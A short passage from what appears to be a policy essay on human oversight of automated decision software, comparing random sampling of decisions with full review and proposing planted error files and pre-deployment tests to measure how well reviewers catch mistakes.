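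Reviewing a random sample of decisions gives reviewers more time for each case, which helps them find faults in a system but can leave many people unprotected. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. A team with 167 hours can look at every decision for one minute, or at a random 500 for 20 minutes each. The sample would contain about five of the wrong decisions, leaving about 95 people without a remedy. But the chance that it contained none is under 1 percent, and 20 minutes is long enough to discover why the software erred. Sampling also can't replace the individual decisions that the Platform Work Directive reserves for humans, although an employer could use it to check how well reviewers make them.

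The evidence is most direct for test cases, such as the extra targets in Becker and colleagues' experiment and the fictional threats at airports. An employer could add 20 files with known errors to every 1,000 that reviewers handle. This would add only 2 percent to the workload and, if ten of the real files have errors, raise the share with errors from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Reviewers would also get prompt feedback. As at airports, they might still miss unfamiliar errors, and monthly scores would be too imprecise to justify disciplining anyone.

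An organisation could also run such a test before it starts using the software, with the caseload and minutes per case it plans to allow. This would provide the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. If trained reviewers caught only a small share of the planted errors, the organisation could give them more time and test again. If they still caught only a small share, hiring more reviewers would not make the system safe to use.
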